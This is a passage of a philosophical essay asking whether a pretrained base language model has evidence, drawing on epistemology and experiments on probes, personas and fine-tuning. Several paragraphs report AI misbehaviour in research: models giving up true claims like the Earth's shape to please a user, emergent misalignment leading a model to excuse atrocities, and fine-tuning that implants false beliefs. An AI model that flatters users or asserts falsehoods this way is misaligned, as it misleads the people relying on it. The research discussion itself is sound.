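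Suppose that a Watcher has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and also 0.6 that it won't. One common measure of inaccuracy adds up the squared distances from the ideal credences. If it rains, the Watcher scores

(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.52

and it scores the same if the day stays dry. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.50 either way. The Watcher could therefore have been closer to the truth whatever the weather did. Joyce proved that, on a range of reasonable measures, all credences that break the laws of probability have this defect.

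In 2006, Hilary Greaves and David Wallace extended the approach to cover evidence. They showed that planning to update on new evidence by Bayes' rule maximizes expected accuracy. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and dark clouds come before 80% of the rainy days and 20% of the dry ones. A Watcher that ignores the clouds and keeps its credence in rain at 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.25. If it moves to 0.8 when the clouds are dark and to 0.2 when they aren't, its expected squared error falls to 0.16. So in one sense it should respond to the clouds, even if it doesn't care whether it rains.

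One could object that accuracy is itself a goal. Pettigrew's arguments use the methods of decision theory, with accuracy in place of utility. But a critic can reply that a Watcher's credence in rain can be too high whether or not the Watcher cares about accuracy, so the subject doesn't need to have that goal.

A bigger limitation is that accuracy-first epistemology starts from credences and doesn't explain what makes a number someone's credence. We could score the forecasts in an old almanac the same way, but nobody thinks the almanac has evidence. The theory weakens the case for requiring goals, but we can't use it to determine whether a network's probabilities are more like a Watcher's credences or an almanac's forecasts.

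### Whether a training loss is an aim

Log loss is also a measure of inaccuracy, so pretraining may give the network a goal of its own, accurate prediction, which would satisfy the goals premise after all. Whether the network has this goal depends on what a desire is.

On the action-based theory that Strawson attacked, a trained network would count as wanting accurate forecasts, because it is disposed to produce them. A standard objection, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that this theory implies that a woman who tends to stutter wants to stutter. Many philosophers therefore prefer a version on which a creature that desires something is disposed to do whatever it *believes* will bring that thing about. A network that wanted accurate forecasts in this sense might steer a text towards repetition if it could influence the text, because repetitive text is easy to predict.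 Pretraining doesn't reward such steering, since the text is already written and the network's forecasts can't change it.

Timothy Schroeder's learning-based theory of desire looks more promising for a network because it allows desires in a creature that can't move or feel. On his view, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. A rat's reward system is part of the rat, but in pretraining, a program outside the network computes the loss and adjusts the weights, and the network doesn't have to represent the loss. Even if the network and the training program together count as a system that wants accurate predictions, that system no longer exists after pretraining, and the finished base model doesn't inherit its learning mechanism.

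A standard that others apply can still give something an aim of its own. Farmers bred sheepdogs for herding, and many sheepdogs now want to herd. Pretraining might have had a similar effect on networks, but a low loss doesn't show that it did, because a network could predict equally well without wanting to. In the coin-toss experiment by Marks and colleagues, the base model showed no sign of preferring either outcome. On present evidence, low loss is better described as a standard developers apply to the network than as something the network wants.

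### Function in place of goals

A heart has the function of pumping blood, and it can do this well or badly without wanting to do it at all. Simion (2024), in *Evidence as Knowledge Indicators*, builds an account of evidence on functions of this kind. A fact e is evidence for p for a subject S if and only if

- S is in a position to know e, and
- P(p | e) > P(p), where P is the probability on S's total evidence.

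To meet the first condition, S needs a cognitive capacity that has the function of producing knowledge, and creatures like S must be able to take in e easily by using it. The fact that there is a table in plain view is part of your evidence even if you aren't paying attention to it, but the fact that someone secretly put a table in the next room is not. Seeing a friend's car in the driveway gives Simion evidence that the friend is at home, but it doesn't give her three-year-old son that evidence, because he can't yet make the connection.

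Simion compares someone who ignores available evidence to lungs that don't take up available oxygen. Both are malfunctioning, and this explains why the person should believe what the evidence supports, regardless of what they want. Desires can even prevent that belief. In one of her cases, a detective is told that witnesses saw the butler stab the victim, but wishful thinking leaves him unable to believe it. On her account, what he was told is still part of his evidence, although E=K implies that it isn't.

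To apply this account to a base model, we need to know whether pretraining gives the model a function. On teleosemantic theories, what an internal state represents depends on its function, which depends on why selection favoured it. For example, natural selection favoured perceptual states in toads that respond to small, dark, moving objects because these states helped toads catch flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training plays the part of selection for a language model, because it retains weights that reduce the loss. They consider it irrelevant that mutations are random and gradient descent isn't, since both processes create a standard for normal and abnormal performance. Fred Dretske's theory fits even more closely, because it ties what a state represents to the information the state carried at the end of the subject's learning period, and pretraining is a learning period.

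Pretraining most obviously gives a network the function of predicting text. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that it can also select for tracking the world, because doing so helps the network predict text. A heart valve has the function of preventing backflow because this helps the heart pump, and parts of a network could similarly have the function of keeping track of objects or places.

Their main example is the network trained on Othello moves. When researchers altered its internal record of the board, its predicted moves changed to fit the altered position, so the network was using that record to predict moves. It also did just as well on games from a family of openings that the researchers had left out of its training. A later analysis found a messier mechanism, in which the network may use thousands of narrow rules to turn board positions into moves. In Llama 2, researchers could use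 a probe to read roughly where places are and when events happened from the model's internal activity.

In Othello, however, the moves determine the board, so a network can't predict the game well by tracking a popular mistake about where the pieces are. But predicting human writing well can mean predicting falsehoods, such as the common claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. An internal state that leads a network to expect this claim in the right contexts does what training selected it to do. Teleosemanticists disagree in a similar way about what the toad's state represents. Karen Neander holds that it represents small, dark, moving objects, while others say that it represents food, because only food helped toads survive.

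On Simion's account, what could be evidence for the network depends on its function. If its function is only to predict text, it could generate knowledge only about text. Its evidence might include the fact that writers often repeat a certain myth about the Great Wall, and it would be working properly when it predicted the myth. If some of its parts have the function of tracking the world, facts about cities or chemical reactions could also be evidence for it, and one of those parts would be malfunctioning if it stored the myth as true.

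Most plausibly, the network as a whole has the function of predicting text, and some parts also have the function of tracking the world, mainly on subjects where tracking the truth helps to predict what people write. The case for evidence about text is therefore stronger than the case for evidence about the world. But even the stronger case is incomplete, because pretraining selects for accurate forecasts, while Simion's condition requires a capacity to generate *knowledge*. Her account doesn't require the network to have goals, but it still faces doubts about whether a network knows anything.

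### The thermometer

Having the function of carrying information may not be enough for having evidence. Dretske defines a state as carrying the information that p if the probability of p is 1, given the state and normal background conditions. A working thermometer that reads 39°C therefore carries the information that the patient's temperature is 39°C. It has the function of carrying this information, but few people would say that it has evidence of a fever.

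Simion could reply that a thermometer's function is to give knowledge to the people who read it, not to generate knowledge of its own. But developers also build language models for people to use. Saying that a network gets its function from selection instead of from a designer doesn't help much. If a factory repeatedly kept its most accurate thermometer and copied it with small variations, the resulting thermometers would get their function from selection and still have no evidence.

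The most obvious thing a thermometer lacks is a way to take other information into account. In direct sunlight it reads too high, and it can't correct for the sun. Strawson describes an even simpler machine, with a round hole and a square hole, that sorts shapes by letting each kind fall through the hole that fits it. It does this reliably without comparing one piece of information with another.

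A base model combines many signals, and later ones can change the significance of earlier ones. If a diary dated 1840 mentions a telephone on its second page, a capable model can treat the diary as fiction or the date as a mistake. This ability bears on Grace Helton's view that you believe something only if you can revise it in response to strong evidence against it. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that in-context learning is a kind of revision. So even on Helton's view, a network could have beliefs that are active during a particular context, although the information stored in its weights might not count as belief.

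But combining and weighing signals isn't hard either. Suppose that one sensor reads 20°C and another reads 24°C, and that the second sensor's errors have four times the variance of the first's. A short program can weight the readings by their reliability:

(1 × 20 + ¼ × 24) / (1 + ¼) = 20.8°C

Most people would hesitate to say that this program has evidence about the weather. Its engineer decided in advance which two signals matter, how much each counts and which question they are used to answer. A base model has no such fixed list. A date, an odd word choice and a fact about chemistry can all affect one forecast, and the same fact can affect forecasts in a recipe, a murder mystery and an exam paper. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly think that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet, to a small degree, some of the conditions for representing the world, and that language models meet them to a much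 higher degree.

The goalless Watcher differs from a thermometer mainly in its experience and this flexible use of information. Anyone who thinks the Watcher has evidence must therefore explain this by its experience, its flexibility or both. If experience is essential, a base model probably has no evidence, with or without goals. If flexibility is enough, a capable base model can reasonably be said to have evidence about the text in its context, even without goals. It is harder to say this of everything the network learned in pretraining, because the flexibility appears within a single context, and a network can use a fact in one context and fail to use it in the next.

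## Whether having evidence requires one consistent point of view

People also fail to use what they know. *Fragmented Models of Belief* (Egan, 2021) describes a case Egan heard from a friend. A power cut stops the film someone is watching, so he goes upstairs to check his email on his computer. When the computer doesn't turn on either, he feels foolish, because he knew that it needs electricity. If having evidence required people always to use all their information, or never to contradict themselves, hardly anybody would have any. A base model may therefore need much less unity to have evidence than the argument against its having any assumes. How much less depends on what makes a person's scattered beliefs belong to one person.

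### A mind in fragments

The best-known example of scattered beliefs is about Princeton, New Jersey. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), reports that he used to believe three things:

- Nassau Street runs roughly east–west.
- The nearby railway runs roughly north–south.
- The street and the railway are roughly parallel.

Lewis used "roughly" to mean "to within 20 degrees". The first two beliefs put the street and the railway at least 50 degrees apart, so the three beliefs can't all be true. Yet he never believed that all three were true together. His explanation is that his beliefs were in overlapping fragments, and different fragments guided him in different situations. One fragment included the direction of the street, another included the direction of the railway, and both included the belief that the street and the railway were parallel. When he put the fragments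 together, he concluded that both run roughly northeast–southwest.

Egan imagines how someone with these beliefs would behave. When someone asks him which way is north, he points across the street if he is on Nassau Street and along the track if he is on the train. No single map of Princeton would explain both answers, but two maps would, if he used a different one in each place.

Most formal theories of belief give a person a single body of beliefs, such as one set of credences, that guides everything the person does. Egan argues that this can't be right even when nobody believes anything false. Lucille can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but if someone asks her whether the child's name was Gretl, she says "Yes, of course". Both responses depend on the same piece of information. We can't explain the first if we give Lucille a high credence that the name was Gretl,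 or the second if we give her a low one.

Robert Stalnaker used fragmentation to explain why people miss consequences of what they believe. According to *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, he held that a person's beliefs are divided among several belief states, so someone might believe P in one state and "if P, then Q" in another without ever concluding Q. Schwarz thinks such models are promising for cases like overlooking an easy checkmate, where a chess player has all the information but doesn't put it together, though he also calls them a crude simplification.

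In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) represent a fragmented mind with an "access table". Each row pairs a situation with the information someone can use in it. Their example is Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If someone mentions her name, he can say where she lives, but if someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. In his table, this information appears in the row for questions that supply a name but not in the row for questions that supply an apartment number.

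An access table doesn't specify what goes on inside the subject. Elga and Rayo say that two aliens with completely different minds could have the same information in the same situation. So we can draw up a table for a base model, with one row for physics textbooks and another for horoscopes. But Elga and Rayo also warn against making the situations too specific, because the table would then only list what the subject does, without explaining it. If a network's answers changed with every small change in wording, its table would need a new row for each prompt, and we would learn little from it about what information the network has.

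Greco, in *Fragmentation and Higher-Order Evidence*, applies the idea to evidence. He argues that evidence can be available for some tasks and not for others, so we should often specify the task when we talk about a person's evidence. Jack has the evidence that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H when he is delivering a letter addressed to her, but he lacks it when he wants to greet the person in 23-H by name.

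Suppose Maya's evidence is A, but she reasonably thinks it is equally likely to be A, B or C, and only A supports P. If she believes whatever her evidence supports, she will believe P and also believe that she probably shouldn't. Partly to avoid this odd result, Greco says that a person may lack evidence, in one sense, about what her evidence is in another sense. On this view, her evidence for any particular task still always settles what that evidence is.

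This offers defenders of the network a way to deal with contradictions in the corpus. They can say that the network has a large body of evidence and that different parts of it are available in different contexts. The requirement of total evidence would then apply one task at a time, with the evidence available for task t in place of all the subject's evidence:

P_t(H) = P(H | E_t)

But we can't use this formula to determine whether the tasks belong to one subject. The two nurses who never talked about their patient's cough and X-ray made no mistake. If a single nurse had heard the cough on Monday and seen the X-ray on Tuesday but never connected them, she would have overlooked something. Her credence in pneumonia should have been 1%, not 10%. An access table could look the same in both cases, with the cough in one row and the X-ray in another. We need some further reason to put all of a base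 model's rows in one table before we can say that the model is one fragmented subject.

### Juries and animals

Groups also test how much disagreement a subject can contain, because people with opposite opinions can share a body of evidence. Greco describes a juror in a civil case who thinks the accused was at fault, then finds that many of the other jurors disagree. They all heard the same testimony and remember it well. They agree on what their evidence is, even though they disagree about what it supports.

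A jury and the spectators in the public gallery hear the same testimony, but only the jury has to return a single verdict. If it ignores an important document, we can criticise the jury as well as its members. This fits Rovane's view that people form a group agent by working towards a joint conclusion. The people who wrote a training corpus are less unified than the spectators, since most of them never read the same things. If a base model has evidence as one subject, its unity has to come from the network and not from those writers.

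Lewis extends his account from minds to data banks, encyclopedias and other bodies of information. He describes two ways to decide what is true according to a contradictory corpus. We could count whatever any one fragment implies. A pretraining corpus would then imply both that Saturn affects people's lives and that it doesn't, but we couldn't safely draw conclusions by combining premises from different fragments. Or we could count only what every fragment implies. That would remove the contradictions, but if the corpus included text by flat-earthers, it would also exclude the claim that the Earth is round. Neither method gives the considered judgement of someone who has weighed the fragments against each other.

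Someone with contradictory beliefs can still have evidence. Williamson holds that a person's evidence is what they know. On this view, a person's evidence is always consistent, because people can know only truths, and truths can't contradict one another. Lewis was wrong about the compass directions of both the street and the railway, so neither belief was part of his evidence, but his true belief that they were parallel could still have been part of it.

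A subject doesn't need an overview of its evidence either. Williamson imagines an animal that takes in information through several senses, perhaps in different formats. To find out that its evidence doesn't include some fact, it would have to search everything it knows and notice that the fact is missing. Even a clever animal might have to wait for a memory to surface and eventually give up. Williamson says that if we dismissed such creatures as irrational, we would risk dismissing ourselves too.

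But the animal's senses do work together. A deer might ignore a faint smell of wolf or the snap of a twig, yet run when it notices both. It combines its evidence even though it can't survey it. This suggests a modest condition for having evidence, that a subject's pieces of evidence can jointly affect what it does. A base model seems to meet this condition within a context. For example, a diary's 1840 date and its mention of a telephone can together lead the model to treat the diary as fiction. It is harder to say whether the model meets the condition across contexts.

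### How a network's fragments differ from a person's

Lewis's fragments had three things in common that made them parts of one mind. They guided the same body, so if he confused his directions, he was the one who got lost. They came from the life of one man, who walked along the street and rode the train. And they were under some pressure to agree. When he noticed the contradiction, he didn't keep one opinion for the street and another for the train.

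In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Rayo and Elga give a theory of rational choice that represents one state of mind by a family of credence functions, each for a different kind of choice. The theory doesn't require people to see every consequence of what they believe, but it does require ordinary people to often think in ways that make their minds more unified.

A base model has something like a single history, because every text in its training corpus adjusted the same weights. In this respect it resembles one person more than two people who never talk. But a person also has a single body, so inconsistent beliefs can conflict when the person acts. David Lewis, for example, once held inconsistent beliefs about the directions of a street and a nearby railroad, and he could walk in only one direction at a time. A base model has no counterpart to this constraint. It can write a physicist's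 column in one context and an astrologer's in another without the two interfering with each other.

Pretraining creates some pressure towards unity, but only towards making the same information available in different contexts. Suppose a network can give a novelist's birthplace in an encyclopedia article but not in a quiz. If the corpus includes quizzes about novelists, this failure raises the loss, and training pushes the network to make the information available in quizzes too. Contradictions between authors create no such pressure. Once pretraining ends, the weights are fixed, and information stops becoming available in new contexts.

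If the texts expressed the network's own opinions, it would contradict itself far more than Lewis did and have no tendency to resolve the contradictions. On the predictor view, the contradictions belong to the texts' authors. The novelist's birthplace is then a better example of fragmentation, because the network has information that would improve its forecasts and fails to use it.

### What changes inside a model when its persona changes

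Researchers have started to measure how much of a model's internal activity depends on the persona, mostly in post-trained models. The role-play study by Sturgeon and colleagues mainly used one such model, Llama 3.3 70B-Instruct. The personas were ten historical figures and five general types from various eras. The researchers wrote 120 false statements that each persona would have believed, such as Darwin's probable belief that light travels through a "luminiferous aether".

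On the probe's scale, 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones. After the researchers trained the model further on 300 answers in each persona's voice, it identified itself as the persona about 98% of the time. But the score for falsehoods the persona would have believed rose by only about 0.05, to 0.43, while true statements the persona would have accepted scored 0.86. When the researchers told the model that many experts disagreed, it defended the false beliefs only 14% of the time, and it often took them back while staying in character.

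Other training had a larger effect. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, starts to behave badly on many other subjects. This training raised the scores of falsehoods that denied or excused historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model defended false claims 56% of the time. So training can change how the model internally sorts true and false statements.

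Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a less stable signal. They used the post-trained version of Gemma 3 27B, and looked for a direction in its internal activity that separated right answers to yes-or-no questions from wrong ones. They chose a direction that still worked when the context told the model that it was "opposite day" and it should answer everything wrongly. Then they added up, over a set of questions, how much higher the right answer scored than the wrong one:

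margin = Σ (score of right answer − score of wrong answer)

The margin is positive when the direction generally separates the answers correctly, and negative when it has reversed.

Researchers replayed two conversations, one about whether the model was conscious and another in which the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. In both, the margin stayed roughly the same for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. The model's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to zero, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming they were conscious and the other denying it, the signal switched back and forth with the speaker.

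Lampinen and colleagues interpret these changes as role-play, not as changes in what the model knows or believes. Their results are compatible with those of Sturgeon and colleagues, since both suggest that most general knowledge survives a change of role. The two sets of results differ most on claims central to the role, perhaps because the personas, questions and methods of reading the signal were different. A signal that reverses whenever the speaker changes is a poor guide to what the network itself takes to be true. Researchers who have tested a signal only in short contexts also can't assume that it means the same thing in long ones.

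Science-fiction stories changed the signal much less than conversations did, even when the story was about a language model that became conscious. This makes it risky to apply the findings to base models, because much of what a base model reads and writes is stories, articles and other people's conversations, and it has no lasting role of its own in any of them.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tested two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. The Assistant Axis is the direction that separates a post-trained model's usual internal activity from its activity when it plays other characters. When the researchers pushed the base models towards the assistant end of this axis, the models more often completed openings such as "My job is to" as therapists or consultants, and less often described a religious or spiritual purpose.

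In a second test, Lu and colleagues had the base version of Gemma process role-play answers that its post-trained version had written. The main dimensions along which the characters differed were nearly identical in the two versions. So a base model already has a common way of organising characters, and post-training seems to keep most of it.

But a base model can represent how characters relate to one another, including how similar each is to an assistant, without being any of them by default. Even in post-trained models, the position on the axis depended more on the user's latest message than on the model's previous position. If post-training holds a persona in place only loosely, we have even less reason to expect one to persist in a base model.

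*Worldviews in Large Language Models* compares a base model with its post-trained version. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B a questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The base model scored within the human range on three of these scales and just below it on "enticing". The post-trained version scored significantly lower on "good", "safe" and "alive". In a separate test on post-trained models, telling them they were AI agents or philosophers barely changed their answers.

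If a network answered as a different person each time, its average score would probably also be close to the human average, so the base model's fairly cheerful scores may not reflect a single view of the world. To distinguish one outlook from many, we would need to check whether the answers within a single run fit together and whether the same pattern appears in the next run.

### Whether a model's answers fit together

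Smolin and Wilder ran this kind of test on post-trained models. Besides the kidney patients, their cases included games of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly the werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the models had to predict. The models had to give probabilities in answer to some questions and decisions in answer to others.

One kind of question offered a bet that gains r points if an event happens and loses one point if it doesn't. If the event has a probability of p, the expected gain is pr − (1 − p), which is positive when

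p > 1 / (r + 1)

With r = 2, a model that maximizes expected score should accept the bet if it assigns the event a probability above 33%. Other questions set the same threshold directly or made a missed case twice as bad as a false alarm. A model with a single degree of belief should change its decision at the same probability in all three versions. The strongest model nearly did, while weaker models often bet only at higher probabilities.

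Smolin and Wilder predicted the most capable models' answers well using a single number for each case. Asking one of the best models for a probability captured over 90% of this predictive power. These assistants' answers about a case are therefore consistent with one another, as a person's might be, and not only plausible individually.

Some of this unity belongs to a particular run, though. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about the same case in five separate runs, then asked repeatedly for a probability after the reasoning in each. About half the variation in the answers depended on which run they came from. Answers from one run helped predict answers from another, but answers from the same run generally worked better. The shared weights seem to give every run a similar starting point, from which each can reach its own opinion.

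Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested how well post-trained chat models stick to five basic claims under pressure: that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that people landed on the Moon, that evolution is true, that the Earth isn't flat, and that 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. In some conversations they told the model that it and the user were friends who should trust each other, and in others they argued that it couldn't really know anything, but they didn't offer specific evidence against the claims.

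Sokol and colleagues found conversations in which models gave up these claims or said they could no longer judge them. Some newer models held out longer and resisted kinds of pressure that had worked on older ones. The researchers take this as evidence that the five claims are not core beliefs for the models under these conditions, but they don't conclude that the models have no core beliefs.

A model that agrees the Earth is flat to preserve a friendship isn't responding to evidence, which counts against treating everything it says as its considered view. But it may have changed what it says without changing what it believes. Post-training could also be partly responsible, since raters often prefer replies that agree with them. The test doesn't carry over easily to a base model. If the context is a dialogue in which one friend keeps pressing another to agree, a base model only has to predict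 whether the second friend gives in. Either answer could be a good prediction, and neither would show that the network had abandoned a belief.

An older study used networks that are in some ways closer to base models, with no assistant persona. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), Betz and Richardson trained small networks from scratch to fill in missing words in synthetic texts. The texts were in an artificial language whose sentences state only that one of 200 objects comes before or after another. After this training, the networks' degrees of belief were inconsistent, even though the texts were consistent.

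One possible cause, which Betz and Richardson cite from earlier work, is a voting paradox like that of Rovane's three judges. Suppose that a third of the texts put three objects in the order a, b, c, a third in the order b, c, a, and a third in the order c, a, b. Each text is consistent, but two thirds of them put a before b, two thirds put b before c, and two thirds put c before a. If a network gave the majority answer to each question, its answers would form a cycle.

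Betz and Richardson then had the networks write texts that expressed their current beliefs, and trained them on those texts. This self-training gradually made their beliefs more consistent and helped them adjust their other beliefs when they received new evidence, roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Without self-training, the networks were much worse at keeping their beliefs coherent as they learned. Self-training supplied something like the pressure that made Lewis fix his ideas about Princeton. But it is further training, so the networks that became coherent were no longer base models. The experiment shows that a text predictor can become more unified, but also that learning to predict text may not be enough to make it so.

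### A shared record and a subject that uses it

The role-play experiments suggest that an assistant's personas share something like a hospital's patient records. A cardiologist and a surgeon can rely on the same records even when they disagree about treatment, but the records aren't another doctor. When a model speaks as Darwin, its internal activity still mostly separates statements that are true today from false ones. If that signal tracks truth, the personas share a record of what is true, but this doesn't show that a single subject uses the record.

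A network could mark statements as true without being a single subject. Like an almanac, it might contain a million such statements and never combine any two of them. A network could also be a single subject without marking statements as true, just as a pollster with no opinion about Saturn is still one person. So whether or not a probe finds a stable signal for truth in a base model, the result wouldn't settle whether the network is a predictor with evidence about text.

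Better evidence that the information has a single user would come from what the network does with it. Suppose one training text says a bridge closed in 1931, and another says a novelist crossed it every day she lived in the town. If, when completing a biography, a letter and a quiz, the network could use both facts to predict when she left, it would be combining its information for many purposes. The evidence would be stronger if correcting the closure date changed its predictions in all three. This test doesn't require the letter and the biography to express the same opinions. A letter writer might not know when the bridge closed, and the network could use the date to predict that writer's mistake.

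On the predictor view, the user of the record is whatever makes these forecasts, and the same weights make them in every context. The network is therefore more unified than the almanac or two nurses who never talk. It falls well short of Rovane's standard, because nothing commits it to removing contradictions or reaching an overall view. But the deer doesn't meet that standard either, and it seems to have evidence.

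Requiring one consistent point of view is therefore too strict a condition for having evidence. It is more reasonable to require that the subject's information can combine to guide what it does. A capable base model plausibly meets this condition when it forecasts text, although unevenly. This claim has little direct support. The experiments that found the most coherent answers used post-trained models, and those on base models mostly measured how the models represent characters, or their average answers. Researchers could learn more by giving base models the same statement in texts by many different authors, then checking which internal signals stay the same and whether the network uses them.

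## Whether training text acts as evidence or only as a cause

A man falls off a ladder, hits his head and wakes up convinced that his sister lives in Lisbon. The blow caused his belief but isn't evidence for it. If his sister had written to tell him she lived there, her letter would be evidence. Pretraining changes a network's weights, and so its predictions. If the training text affects the network only in the way the blow affected the man, it explains the network's predictions but isn't part of its evidence.

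One difference is that the letter's effect depends on its content. If his sister had written from Porto, the man would have believed she lived in Porto. But this condition is too weak, because a hard disk's contents also depend on the text copied to it. People do more with a letter than store it. The man can combine it with a timetable to work out when her flight lands. He will trust it less if she often lies, and change his mind if she rings from Oslo. If he only half remembers it, he should be less sure of the address.

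This suggests four tests for a network: whether it combines information from separate documents, weighs sources by their reliability, changes its answers in response to counterevidence, and has confidence that matches its accuracy. None is decisive, because simple devices can pass some of them and people with plenty of evidence sometimes fail them.

Most of the relevant experiments use fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, usually on a small set of documents. This lets researchers control which facts the model learns. When they fine-tune a base model only to predict more text, this is much like extra pretraining. Experiments on assistants are a less direct guide to base models.

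### Combining separate documents

In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund, Stickland and colleagues fine-tuned base versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. The descriptions said that one chatbot, Pangolin, answers in German, but included no examples of its answers. The researchers then tested whether the model would reply in German to a question addressed to Pangolin. When the training set repeated one sentence about each chatbot 300 times, the largest GPT-3 model did at most 6% of the chatbots' tasks correctly, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. With 300 differently worded descriptions of each chatbot, it did 17% correctly.

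In a harder version, the question referred to the chatbot only as "Latent's AI assistant". The model had to combine a document saying that the company Latent made Pangolin with another saying that Pangolin speaks German. The best model scored 9% across all the chatbots. With one wording of the prompt, though, GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time, which they could hardly have done without combining the two documents.

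The need for paraphrases counts against treating the documents as evidence. Someone who reads a sentence 300 times has the same evidence as someone who reads it once, and either could act on it. The network apparently had to be trained on a fact in many forms before it could use that fact in a new form. This matters less in pretraining, where important facts usually appear in many forms.

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) got much better results from assistants in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements of the distance or direction between "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. No single statement identified the city, but together they implied that it was Paris. They did the same for four other cities. When asked which city a number stood for, the models were right 56% of the time. They also gave the right local food an average probability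 of 57% when the other options came from neighbouring countries.

GPT-3.5 failed at this task when the researchers instead put up to 200 of the statements in its context and asked for an immediate answer. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the fine-tuned models had probably worked out the locations during training, rather than recalling the statements and working them out when asked.

Another of their tasks resembles the gambler's coin. Each training example reported the result of a toss, and the models had to learn whether the coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. A single toss says very little about this. One head favours the 80% coin by only 8 to 7, and one tail favours the 70% coin by 3 to 2. But the evidence adds up. After 80 heads and 20 tails, the odds in favour of the 80% coin have grown by a factor of

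(8/7)⁸⁰ × (2/3)²⁰ ≈ 13

The models did not estimate the bias very accurately, but the probabilities they gave to the two options showed which coin a model had learned from in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all eight for GPT-4. The city task is better evidence that training text can be more than a cause, because a simple counter could also add up coin tosses. To name a dish from City 50337, a model has to combine thousands of distances with what it already knew about geography and food.

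In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether a model could infer a chatbot's name from its behaviour. They trained GPT-4o, an assistant, on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Then they gave it a conversation in which it had apparently been answering like one of them, and asked for its name. After answers in German, it was more likely to call itself Pangolin, the German-speaking chatbot. Another chatbot, Axolotl, used mostly words beginning with vowels. Answers in that style were good evidence for the name Axolotl, but after them the model was less likely to call itself that.

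Base models can also fail to draw a simple inference from a single document. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned base GPT-3 models on invented facts, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. When the documents put the description before the name, the largest model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the documents put the name first and the model was later given only the description, it assigned the right name no more probability than a random one. Models can make the inference when the original sentence is in their context.

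Jack has a similar problem. He knows where Beatrice Ogden lives but can't say who lives in 23-H. But if someone suggested Beatrice's name, he would probably recognise it as correct, whereas the network gave the correct name no higher probability than other names.

The reversal curse seems to come from the usual way of training language models. A sentence that starts with a name trains a left-to-right predictor to get from the name to the description, but not the reverse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversal test on which Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by training on each text backwards as well as forwards, while keeping names intact. So neural networks don't have to fail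 this way. But an ordinary base model learns different things from "A is B" and "B is A", even though they state the same fact, which makes it hard to say that the model simply has the fact as evidence.

These experiments show that training can combine documents, but they are a poor guide to how well the best current base models do it. The base models tested are now old, and larger models did better in both the chatbot and the city experiments.

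### Weighing sources by their reliability

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested a base model, Pythia 2.8B. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. They trained the model on questions and answers that used these strings, and on definitions that matched each string to a person. Each definition began with one of two tags, also a random string. Definitions with one tag always fitted the answers, and definitions with the other never did. In effect, the tags labelled a reliable source and an unreliable one, but the model could learn which was which only from whether the definitions fitted the answers.

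The researchers then trained the model on new definitions with both tags, this time without any questions or answers. The model did better on questions about strings that the reliable tag had introduced, by a small but statistically significant margin. It had learned to predict both kinds of definition about equally well, so better memorisation of one kind doesn't explain the difference. Unlike the effects of a blow to the head, the effects of this training depended on the source's record. The model made more use of definitions from the source with the better record, even though nothing in the second stage rewarded this.

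One result doesn't fit this picture. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly whom a string stood for, it did better with definitions that had a new tag than with those that had the reliable one, whereas a sensible reader would prefer a source with a perfect record to an unknown one. The researchers couldn't explain this result, although the reliable tag did better when they combined the two training stages.

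In a simpler test from their chatbot research, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned base GPT-3 on conflicting descriptions that two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave of 60 chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also showed which outlet was right. The model then had to say what the other 20 did. When TechNews had been right 75% of the time, the model agreed with it 92% of the time. When the outlets had been equally reliable, it agreed with TechNews 60% of the time. A person who had to give one answer per chatbot would also do best by always following the more reliable outlet.

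More realistic documents gave a weaker result. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an assistant, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, on 40,000 generated news articles, textbooks, academic papers and other documents that all treated the same false claim as true. Making the people and institutions in the documents look more or less credible had no strong effect on whether the model adopted the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language somewhat reduced the documents' effect on the model, but it also made them more generic.

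This may be consistent with weighing sources, because many weak sources can add up to strong evidence. Suppose each source is right only 55% of the time on a yes-or-no question. If 40 independent sources agree, they favour their answer by (0.55/0.45)⁴⁰, or about 3,000 to 1. With 40,000 independent documents, the credibility of each one would hardly matter. But these documents weren't independent, since the same procedure produced them all from one description. A careful reader might have become suspicious when so many repeated the same unusual details.

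### Giving way to counterevidence

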